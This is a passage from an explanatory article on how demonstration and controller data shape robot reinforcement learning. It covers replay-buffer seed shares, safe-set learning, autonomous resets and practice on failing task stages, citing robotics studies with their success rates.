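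The trained policies also finished every task faster on average than the controller that supplied their data, in some cases by more than half. A demonstration has to lead the learner to the reward, but it can include detours because the learner can remove them later.

Without further learning on the physical Spot, the finished policies succeeded in 10 of 10 trials at walking to the target, 9 of 10 at pushing the box, 10 of 10 at standing the tyre up and 8 of 10 at rolling it. These trials show that policies trained with MPC data can work on hardware, but data size and quality were compared only in simulation.

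### Varied situations, one method

In the same study, a learner failed completely when its seed data mixed several ways of rolling the tyre. The data came from an early version of the controller, whose cost function had no penalty for touching the tyre with the legs or body, so the controller sometimes kicked the tyre, pushed it with a shoulder or stepped into it. The controller had succeeded slightly more often in this data than in the seed data that worked. Adding penalties for leg and body contact took a few minutes and made the controller use the arm every time.

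Schuck and colleagues attribute the failure to the actor, which can represent only one typical action in each state. A cloned policy with this limitation may average the different methods. Their learner didn't copy actions, however, so the cause must be less direct. A likely cause is the critic's target, r + γQ(s′, a′), where the actor chooses a′. If the actor usually uses the arm, its choices don't match the recorded actions in states where the robot was kicking the tyre, so the critic has to extrapolate the values along those trajectories. Splitting the data between several methods also leaves fewer examples of each. The experiment covered only one task, so it doesn't show that every learner needs data in a single style.

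To get both coverage and consistency, an operator can vary the object's position, the robot's starting pose and the small errors they correct, but always use the same grasp and pass obstacles on the same side.

Using several operators makes this harder. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a real arm with a wrist camera to search shelves and cabinets, then hand over to a pretrained policy that grasped the object. For two bookshelf tasks, four people recorded 250 demonstrations of varying quality, about half of them successful. For the most complex scene, the researchers used only 50 demonstrations, 94% of them successful. With their method, the arm found and grasped the object in 44% of trials on each bookshelf task and 50% in the complex scene.

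Fifty good demonstrations were enough for a similar result in a harder scene. But Hu and colleagues used the two datasets for different tasks, so the results don't show which dataset would have worked better on the same task. The arm also didn't learn online in these tasks.

### Why failures help a critic and harm a copy

Suppose the seed data contains ten visits to a position just above a socket. In six, the operator pushes straight down and the plug goes in. In the other four, the operator drifts left and the plug misses. A policy cloned from all ten learns to drift left 40% of the time, or to move down at a slant, because its training doesn't mark the four misses as mistakes.

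A critic is also trained on the rewards. With a reward of 1 for insertion, its estimate for pushing down approaches 1 and its estimate for drifting left approaches 0. Without the four failures, the critic would have no data on drifting left, so it would have to extrapolate and might overestimate that action when the online phase begins. A risk estimator depends on failures even more, as in the example of the cup at the edge of the table.

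*Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a drawer-opening task to test learning from poor demonstration data, half of which was random actions. Behaviour cloning failed, but TD3+BC, which combines imitation with a critic, still learned a good policy.

Hu and colleagues found a smaller difference on a real arm. The arm learned to pick up an object from 100 mediocre demonstrations, and its policy received only the joint angles and the object's initial position. A policy cloned from the successful demonstrations picked up the object in 41% of trials. With the same inputs, a method that weights each recorded action by its estimated advantage, much like AWAC, reached 62%. Giving the critic the object's current position during training raised this to 71%, and a further 1,200 steps of practice on the robot raised it to 89%.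 Without that extra information, practice lowered the success rate from 62% to 55%. Reinforcement learning can get more out of poor demonstrations than cloning can, but only if the critic estimates their value accurately.

When the reward is sparse, a critic learns nothing from failures alone because every value stays at zero. Demonstrations that stop short of the goal can still help a robot that has already learned to finish the task. In Sun and colleagues' simulated obstacle task, experienced learners that received only such partial demonstrations later succeeded in 83% to 100% of test episodes on average, but some collided far more often with these demonstrations than without them.

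Unlike failures, recoveries end well, and both a critic and a cloned policy can learn from them. But a cloned policy may also learn the mistake that came before the correction. If an operator drifts 3 millimetres to the left and then corrects it, the recording contains examples of both drifting and correcting. A simple remedy is to start recording with the gripper already 3 millimetres off, so that the log contains only the correction.

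Schuck and colleagues attribute the poor results of imitation on their MPC data to a lack of corrections. Diffusion Policy, trained on millions of successful samples, reached at most 10% success on the three harder Spot tasks. Their reinforcement learner reached at least 98% because it made its own mistakes during training and learned from the results. Mistakes do no damage in a simulator, so discarding the controller's failed episodes mattered little. On a physical robot, a recorded failure may save the learner from repeating it, so failed episodes are worth keeping for the critic, separate from the imitation data.

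### Too few demonstrations can close a safe set

Having enough data also matters for a learner that builds a safe set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) studied this in simulated navigation with a method based on LS3, in which every plan has to end in a state that a classifier labels safe. The method needs demonstrations that reach the goal, to show what works, and demonstrations of deliberate collisions with an obstacle, to show where the limits are.

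Learning failed below a threshold number of demonstrations. A robot that had to steer around a block earned no reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. In a narrow passage between two chambers, the threshold was 50. When the robot controlled its acceleration instead of its velocity, none of the numbers tested was enough.

The cause was a shrinking safe set. As a simplified example, suppose a state halfway to the goal appears in 25 successful demonstrations, and the classifier estimates the share of visits to that state that ended in success. If the robot then passes through the state in 50 failed episodes, the share falls from 100% to 33% (25 of 75), and the planner may no longer accept the state. With 125 demonstrations, the same failures would lower the share only to 71%. As the planner rejects more good routes, the robot succeeds less often and the set shrinks further. In one experiment,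 the robot ended up staying at its starting position.

Quessy and colleagues propose a remedy called optimistic forgetting, which deletes the last 25 episodes from the buffer if their return is too low. In the calculation above, the share would never fall below 25 out of 50. With this change, the robot that steered around the block needed only 25 demonstrations, and the one that controlled its acceleration learned the task from 125.

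The name is accurate because the method assumes that the robot's failures are weak evidence of whether the demonstrated route is safe. That assumption was true in these tasks. On a physical robot, the deleted episodes could include real collisions, which are the most important data for a constraint estimator to keep. Deleting them only from the data for the safe set and the value function would be more cautious, but Quessy and colleagues did not test this.

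They also compared three datasets of the same size, each with 100 goal-reaching and 100 obstacle-hitting trajectories. Hand-written controllers produced all the data in the first dataset and only the collisions in the second. A learner produced all the data in the third, after practising without a task and with a reward for developing varied behaviour.

The hand-written controllers' data led to the fastest learning. The learned behaviours reached the goal but had trouble stopping there, which made the value function less precise. But after 50 online episodes, the most varied dataset had produced a larger safe set and a more detailed value function. Quessy and colleagues conclude that a safe learner needs a balance of good and varied trajectories. They infer safer exploration from maps of what the learner had learned, which are weaker evidence than a count of collisions. Developing the variety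 also took four million simulated steps of practice, including crashes.

### Deciding how much to collect

About 20 demonstrations is a reasonable first batch for a short task on a real arm, since SERL, HIL-SERL and Res-HIL all started with that number. Where the demonstrations start matters more than how many there are. An operator can list what will vary between episodes, such as the socket's position and the peg's tilt, and spread the recordings across the range of each, including the extremes. Cutting idle time and recording a few corrections from deliberately bad positions are also worthwhile.

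Testing the cloned policy shows what to add. If the gripper goes to the wrong place, the recordings probably need more starting positions. If it reaches the object but fumbles the grasp, more corrections near the object or some reinforcement learning practice may help. Ten test episodes are too few to tell whether another 25 demonstrations made a difference. When Cowling tested the same policy twice on the same ten placements, the number of successes differed by two on average.

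The starting policy only has to succeed often enough to earn some rewards when online learning begins. At a success rate of 5%, the robot needs 20 episodes on average for each success. At 36%, the rate of Res-HIL's starting policy on the easier peg task, it needs fewer than three. Raising the rate to 84% with another 80 demonstrations would lower this only to 1.2, so the robot would reach rewards only slightly sooner. The extra demonstrations would still cut the number of failures per 100 episodes from 64 to 16. They are probably worth the time if a failure means a crashed drone, but online practice is probably a better use of it if a failure only leaves a peg beside its hole.

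None of these numbers carries over directly to another task. One demonstration was enough for a plug that always started in the same place, while the tyre took four million samples. The total time is easier to plan for than the number of demonstrations. *RL-100* (2025) trained policies for several tasks on real robots. People recorded 804 episodes in 12.5 hours, and the robots then collected about 7,000 more in another 85 hours by running their own policies.

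## How long does the seed data shape an autonomous run?

After the handover, most new data come from the robot. In the *RL-100* runs, the robots' own episodes eventually outnumbered the human ones almost nine to one. In an autonomous run, the robot repeats a cycle with little or no human help. It attempts the task, a program evaluates the result, a reset routine restores the scene, and the learner updates from a buffer that includes the new attempt. The amount of seed data stays fixed, so its share of the buffer shrinks as attempts accumulate.

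### A shrinking share or a fixed one

Suppose the seed data contain 5,000 transitions and the robot adds 95,000 of its own, which takes a little over two and a half hours of motion at 10 hertz. If the program samples uniformly from the buffer, about 5% of each batch comes from the seed data, or about 13 transitions in a batch of 256. If it instead draws equally from the seed data and the robot's own data, as RLPD does, the share stays at 50%.

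| Online transitions so far | Seed share, uniform sampling | Seed share, equal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 20% | 50% |
| 45,000 | 10% | 50% |
| 95,000 | 5% | 50% |

If the learner trains on one batch per online step, about 16% of all training samples come from the seed data under uniform sampling. More than half of those seed samples are drawn in the first 20,000 steps. Under equal sampling, each seed transition is still drawn 19 times as often as each online one at the end of the run. The effect of this repetition is less than proportional, because the critic barely changes once its estimate for a transition matches the target.

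Seed data also affect the run indirectly by shaping the first policy, which determines where the robot goes and therefore what the online data contain. The batch share doesn't measure this effect. If the demonstrator always passed a tyre on the left, the car will probably do the same in its early laps. Deleting the demonstrations later would not add laps on the right to the online data.

### Choosing a gait through the replay buffer

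A walking robot can often earn the same reward with very different gaits. Xing and colleagues used this to test whether controller data have a lasting effect on behaviour. They trained a simulated two-legged walker with a reward that depended only on the speed of its torso. Without controller data, it learned to scoot with its torso dragging on the ground.

They then held the share of MPC transitions in the buffer constant throughout training. At a 25% share, 95,000 online transitions would need almost 32,000 from the controller instead of 5,000. With this share, the walker learned the controller's upright gait in all five training runs with each of two learning algorithms. A simulated four-legged Go2 robot also learned the controller's trot in all five runs, but it vibrated its legs when trained without controller data.

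Higher shares of seed data did not produce regular gaits. At 50% and 75%, the walker still earned a high reward but jumped, fell and stepped erratically. At 100%, where the learner never trained on its own experience, the reward dropped too.

Xing and colleagues explain the effect through the actor's updates:

1. The program draws states from the buffer and changes the actor so that it chooses actions with higher estimated values in those states.
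2. Without controller data, the buffer contains only states that the robot has reached by itself. Once the walker starts scooting, the actor mostly learns to scoot better.
3. With controller data, some of the updates concern upright walking. The actor learns what to do there, using its own actions instead of copying the controller's.
4. The robot then spends more time upright, so its own data also begin to support walking.

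If the controller's share is too large, most updates concern states the robot can't yet reach reliably, and too few concern the states it actually visits. The walker's posture fits this explanation. After 200,000 steps, its torso was about 1.23 metres above the ground with the 25% share and 0.20 metres without controller data.

The type of controller data also mattered. The Go2 learned to bound when Xing and colleagues replaced the trotting data with bounding data, without changing the reward or training procedure. With a 25% share of suitable data, it also completed a barrel roll that it had failed to learn from the same reward alone. But mixing trajectories recorded at widely different commanded speeds did not always preserve a clean gait, another case in which consistent data were easier to learn from than a mixture.

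The effect may not last indefinitely. Once the robot moves like the controller, its own data cover much the same states, so the controller data add little. The reward also doesn't penalise gradual changes in gait. In some of the Go2 runs, the gait drifted after long training while the reward stayed high. Xing and colleagues consider this drift consistent with their explanation but not conclusive evidence for it.

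All of this training took place in simulation. The finished policy trotted stably on a real Go2, but the researchers judged those trials only qualitatively. The results therefore show that controller data can determine the gait a simulated learner settles on, but not how long the effect would last if the learning happened on hardware.

These results only partly conflict with RLPD, which works well with a 50% share of seed data. At that share, the walker's reward also stayed high, and only its gait got worse. An insertion task leaves less room for this kind of variation because the peg either goes in or doesn't, and a study that reports only success rates wouldn't reveal ugly or damaging movement. Probably no single share is best for both task success and movement quality.

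### Slow laps and fast driving

In *FastRLAP*, half of every training batch came from one slow human lap, yet the small car learned to drive much faster than the person had. On the shortest course, the lap lasted 17 seconds. At 10 commands a second, it gave only about 170 seed transitions, which the learner reused throughout the run.

The slow driving in the seed data did not keep the car slow, because the car was rewarded for speed towards the next checkpoint and penalized for collisions and for getting stuck, so the critic could learn that faster driving was better. The walker earned the same reward for scooting and walking at the same speed, so the controller data could determine which one it learned.

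A simple program kept the car practising by choosing the next checkpoint and detecting when the car was stuck or had collided. If the car moved less than half a metre in three seconds, the program treated it as stuck, picked a random steering angle and reversed the car a short distance. High sideways acceleration counted as a collision. Stachowicz and colleagues report that training needed no human interventions.

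The table shows lap times in seconds on the five real courses. The expert was a person who drove the car while watching it from outside.

| Course | Slow human lap | Car's best | Median of car's last five | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor loop, 70 m | 54 | 32.7 | 39.0 | 25 |
| Indoor loop, 120 m | 70 | 44.2 | 65.7 | 43 |
| Indoor course with hairpins | 17 | 10.9 | 11.7 | 7 |
| Outdoor loop, 60 m | 43 | 17.1 | 22.7 | 18 |
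| Outdoor loop, 120 m | 160 | 62.1 | 94.0 | 40 |

The car always beat the slow lap. Its best lap was close to the expert's or better on two courses, but at least 30% slower on the other three. Online training typically took less than 20 minutes, though the car needed about 30 minutes to nearly match the expert on the first two courses. Stachowicz and colleagues had also pretrained the car's image encoder on recordings of a different robot driving slowly outdoors.

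On the hairpin course, they also trained the car without the slow lap in its batches. This run used the same checkpoints, so the comparison isolates the effect of the recorded transitions fairly well. The first complete lap took 239 seconds, compared with 117 when the slow lap was included. Over the last five laps, the median time was 62.6 seconds rather than 13.3, with a median of 12 collisions per lap rather than none. The 17 seconds of seed data thus still made a difference at the end of the run. This is some of the most direct hardware evidence that seed data can reduce collisions, though it comes from one course and the paper doesn't report repeated runs for it.

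Even with the slow lap, the car often hit obstacles early in training. It could practise alone because it was small, its speed was capped at 3.5 metres per second indoors and 4.5 outdoors, and it could usually back away from whatever it hit. A drone can't practise alone this way because it can't reverse out of a crash.

Real robots can also learn a different strategy from the one in the seed data. *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL* (Mendonca, Panov and colleagues, 2024) trained Spot robots to move chairs, sweep up a paper bag and stand a long-handled dustpan upright. For the dustpan, a script first filled the buffer with its attempts, and the robot then practised with RLPD. The robot learned instead to raise the dustpan and drop it so that it landed on its base. A policy trained only on the script's data stayed close to the script's successful attempts.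 Both policies succeeded about 60% of the time, so the seed data had helped the robot find a reward without determining the method it would use.

### Who puts the object back?

A robot that practises alone has to return to a useful starting state after each attempt. The Spot robots did this by alternating between goals. After a robot moved a chair to one side of its pen, it had to move the chair back. For sweeping, a second robot picked up the bag and dropped it where the first could sweep it again. These resets kept runs going for 8 to 15 hours, and the final policies succeeded about 80% of the time on average.

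Resetting is harder for a robot hand, because a dropped object can land anywhere within reach. *REBOOT*, by Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues, used human demonstrations only to train the reset. An operator used a 3D mouse to guide the arm in picking up an object from the table, and behaviour cloning turned the recordings into a reset policy. The hand then used reinforcement learning to learn to rotate the object into a requested position, a skill that is difficult to demonstrate remotely.

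The first object needed 160 reset demonstrations, and each further object needed 30. Recording all of them took less than two hours. The resulting policies picked up a three-pronged object 61% of the time, a T-shaped pipe 67% of the time and a toy football 37% of the time. An unreliable reset is tolerable if the robot can try again. If attempts were independent, a policy that succeeds 61% of the time would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time.

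Repeated reset attempts often aren't independent, because a policy that fails in one position may repeat the same useless movement there. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a second reset policy on demonstrations of the current object alone and used it in a fifth of the episodes. When one policy failed in a position, the other was then less likely to fail there too.

For the rotation skill, the seed data were transitions from the hand's own earlier tasks. They made up half of each batch, and transitions from the new task made up the other half. A classifier trained on 400 images of the goal supplied the rewards. Transitions recorded with a different object kept the rewards from their original task, since nearly all of them would have counted as failures in the new task.

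| New task | Earlier data | With earlier data | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-pronged object, new position | Same object, another position | 80% success after about 6 hours | A similar rate after more than 10 hours |
| T-shaped pipe | Three-pronged object | 60% after 6 hours | 60% after 13 hours |
| Toy football | Both other objects | 30% after 5 hours | 20% after at least 16 hours |

The first comparison uses two different target positions, which Hu and colleagues expected to be about equally hard. Their baseline without earlier data also made one update per robot step, while REBOOT made four, so some of the speed-up may come from the extra updates.

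Further runs on the hand give better evidence that the old data helped. The hand learned considerably faster with 60,000 old transitions than with 30,000, both drawn at random from the same earlier run. Loading the old data also worked better than continuing from the old policy's network. Data from the football helped with the three-pronged object almost as much as data from that same object, while data from the pipe helped less. Similar movement may matter more than similar shape. Hu and colleagues suggest that the pipe data helped less because the football and the three-pronged object both turn in the palm, whereas the pipe has to flip.

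### Keeping data from one run to the next

REBOOT reuses data when the task changes. In *Replay across Experiments*, Tirumala, Lampe and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly for keeping data from earlier experiments, including runs that differ only in random seed or settings. They report better exploration and final performance with several learning algorithms, on locomotion and manipulation tasks. The benefits persisted when they varied the amount and quality of the old data.

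There is a strong economic case for reusing data from earlier runs on a physical robot. A failed run may have taken a day of robot time and caused some wear, but its transitions still describe how the robot moves. Starting the next run with an empty buffer would mean collecting the same information again. With reuse, one run's online data become the next run's seed data, and the original demonstrations may remain in use for months.

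Old transitions can become wrong, however. If someone replaces a worn gripper pad, the recorded friction no longer applies. If the low-level controller changes, the same command leads to a different movement. The archive therefore needs to record the hardware, the controller version and the reward function, so that the program can recompute rewards and leave out data that no longer matches the robot.

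### Practising only the parts that fail

Autonomous practice can waste most of its time on things the robot already does well. Suppose a task has four stages, three of which succeed 95% of the time and one 50%. The whole task succeeds in

0.95³ × 0.5 ≈ 0.43

of the attempts. Raising the weak stage to 95% would raise this to 0.81, whereas making the other three perfect would raise it only to 0.5.

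Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, built a system called PARTS around this observation. It uses a frozen vision-language-action model that was first fine-tuned on demonstrations of the whole task. People watch the model's attempts and identify the stages that fail. For each of these stages, a small residual policy learns corrections to the model's actions and receives a reward when the stage succeeds. When the stage ends, the frozen model takes control again.

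This gives the learner many more attempts. The full tasks lasted 20 to 120 seconds, and the weak stages usually 3 to 15. Half an hour of motion is enough for 15 attempts at a two-minute task or 180 at a ten-second stage.

After 29 minutes of practice, a real arm unplugged a cable from one router and plugged it into another in 19 of 20 trials, up from 10 of 20 before. Successful attempts took an average of 20.1 seconds, down from 35.8. When sorting ten LEGO bricks, the frozen model often didn't close its grippers far enough because it had learned from larger bricks. After 17 minutes of practice at correcting only the gripper opening, the average share of bricks sorted rose from 54% to 82%.

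With the same amount of robot motion on the cable task, three other methods succeeded in 14, 13 and 4 of the 20 trials. EXPO-FT scored lowest, but it normally relies on human corrections, which Su and colleagues withheld from every method. The comparison is therefore a fair test of how well a robot learns alone, but not of EXPO-FT as its developers use it.

A robot that practises one stage in isolation may start every attempt from nearly the same position and learn corrections that work only there. To address this, PARTS occasionally trains new networks on all the successful attempts so far and a random fraction of the failures, then sends the new policy back to the robot. The robot's own successes therefore serve much of the purpose that demonstrations serve in other methods. The original demonstrations still influence the robot throughout, because the frozen model performs every other stage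 and proposes the actions that the residual policies correct.

Coding agents wrote the programs that detect success, switch between policies and reset the scene, but people still specified what each program had to do and checked its decisions. When the task was to put earbuds into their case, a person had to check the labels because a seated earbud looked so much like one resting on top. A person also had to take out the earbuds the robot had inserted.

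### Phasing out the copying but keeping the situations

Phasing out demonstrations keeps them from limiting later improvement, but the robot can then lose skills they covered, especially skills for rare situations.

Suppose a change to a grasping policy raises success by 2 percentage points in ordinary situations and lowers it by 50 points in a difficult one. If the difficult situation makes up 1% of training, average success rises by about 1.5 points, so the learner accepts the change. If it makes up 10%, average success falls by 3.2 points and the learner rejects the change. Including rare situations often enough in training can therefore preserve a skill even if the robot no longer imitates a demonstrator.

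In *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations*, Krishnan, Rengarajan and colleagues (2026) observed such a loss in simulation. They began with a policy cloned from the output of a program that proposes grasps, then improved it with reinforcement learning. They divided the situations in which the improved policies kept failing into two groups. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset demonstrated where to hold the object in one group, while the researchers kept the other group hidden. One 32-minute session produced 58 usable demonstrations.

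The researchers then restarted from the same cloned policy, and the learner faced a situation from the demonstrations in 10% of the training episodes. The weight on copying the demonstrated grasps fell to zero over the first 40 of 150 training rounds, but these situations kept appearing until the end.

| Policy | Unseen objects, not tilted | Demonstrated hard cases | Hidden hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
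| Cloned, before reinforcement learning | 58.6% | 37.3% | 33.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 83.1% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with demonstrations | 85.2% | 45.2% | 33.6% |

Reinforcement learning alone made the policy much better on average but worse on the hard cases. With the demonstrations, the policy improved by about as much on ordinary objects and matched, but did not exceed, the cloned policy's success rate on the hidden cases. The demonstrations therefore preserved an existing skill on those cases instead of adding a new one. Most hidden cases involved a demonstrated object in a different pose, so the result isn't evidence of transfer to new kinds of object.

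The size of the benefit is uncertain. Krishnan and colleagues chose the hard cases because reinforcement learning alone had failed on them, which puts that method at a disadvantage. A new run of reinforcement learning alone, not used in the selection, reached 26.1% on the hidden cases, which narrows the gap from about ten points to seven and a half. The learner with demonstrations also practised the hard situations more often, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the person's grasps from that of the extra practice. The advantage on hard cases did not appear when the researchers tried the policies on a simulated arm that sorted objects into bins.

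The study gives some support both for and against phasing out. In an earlier experiment with other objects, copying in every demonstration episode pulled the policy away from grasps that already worked, so the researchers made the copying conditional on success and let it fade. But success on the demonstrated cases fell from 52.5% at round 25 to 45.2% at the end, even though those situations were still in training. Fading the imitation term while continuing to train on the rare situations seems a sensible default. On a physical robot, these would include recorded collisions and near misses, because a competent policy stops producing new ones.

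### Does autonomous practice save human effort?

Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, doubt that it does. They studied a simple form of self-improvement called autonomous imitation learning. A policy cloned from demonstrations attempts the task, a program keeps the successful attempts, and a new policy learns from those and the demonstrations.

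Their first objection concerns preparation. They wanted a robot to fold laundry and simplified the task to folding a sock, but even a classifier trained on 200 demonstrations and 700 labelled attempts misjudged the result 10% to 20% of the time. They switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, where success was easy to detect. But over several hundred attempts in a day, the same policy became less successful, probably because handling gradually deformed the mitt. Its performance recovered after the mitt was left alone for several hours. The mitt also got stuck or fell out of reach about once in 100 attempts, until they tied a string to it. They ended up using two rigid objects instead, a roll of tape and a plastic nut.

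The second objection is that the data the robot collected autonomously helped little. Across two real tasks and five simulated ones, adding the robot's own successes to the training data improved performance by 10% to 20% on average, and further rounds of collection usually added little. A few additional human demonstrations generally helped more than even ten times as much autonomous data. Demonstrations that started near the robot's failures helped most. The study included more than 10,000 real-world test attempts and over 100 hours of autonomous collection, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

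This is probably because filtering for success mostly keeps attempts from situations the robot can already handle. Reinforcement learning also learns from failures and can find actions that no demonstration contains, as the car did when it drove faster than the human demonstration lap. Mirchandani and colleagues tried some offline reinforcement learning but did not test a learner that keeps updating online. They also trained each policy from scratch on a single task, so their second objection applies less directly to PARTS or REBOOT.

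Online practice beat 80 extra demonstrations in the Res-HIL experiments, but it did not save much human time because an operator supervised it. For skills such as rotating an object in a robot hand, extra demonstrations may not be a realistic alternative.

The objection about preparation remains strong. FastRLAP needed a car that could survive collisions, the Spot robots needed a mapped pen with railings, and PARTS needed people to define each weak stage. Published training times usually exclude this work. The time reported for PARTS includes only the robot's movement during practice, not physical resets or pauses for updates.

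Whether the preparation is worthwhile depends largely on how often it can be reused. Suppose building a reliable reset and success detector takes ten hours of human work, and recording one demonstration takes a minute. For a single task, spending those ten hours on recording 600 demonstrations would often be the better choice. If 20 tasks can share the equipment, the work per task falls to 30 minutes, enough time to record 30 demonstrations. REBOOT made a similar saving on a small scale with its resets, which needed 160 demonstrations for the first object and 30 for each new one.
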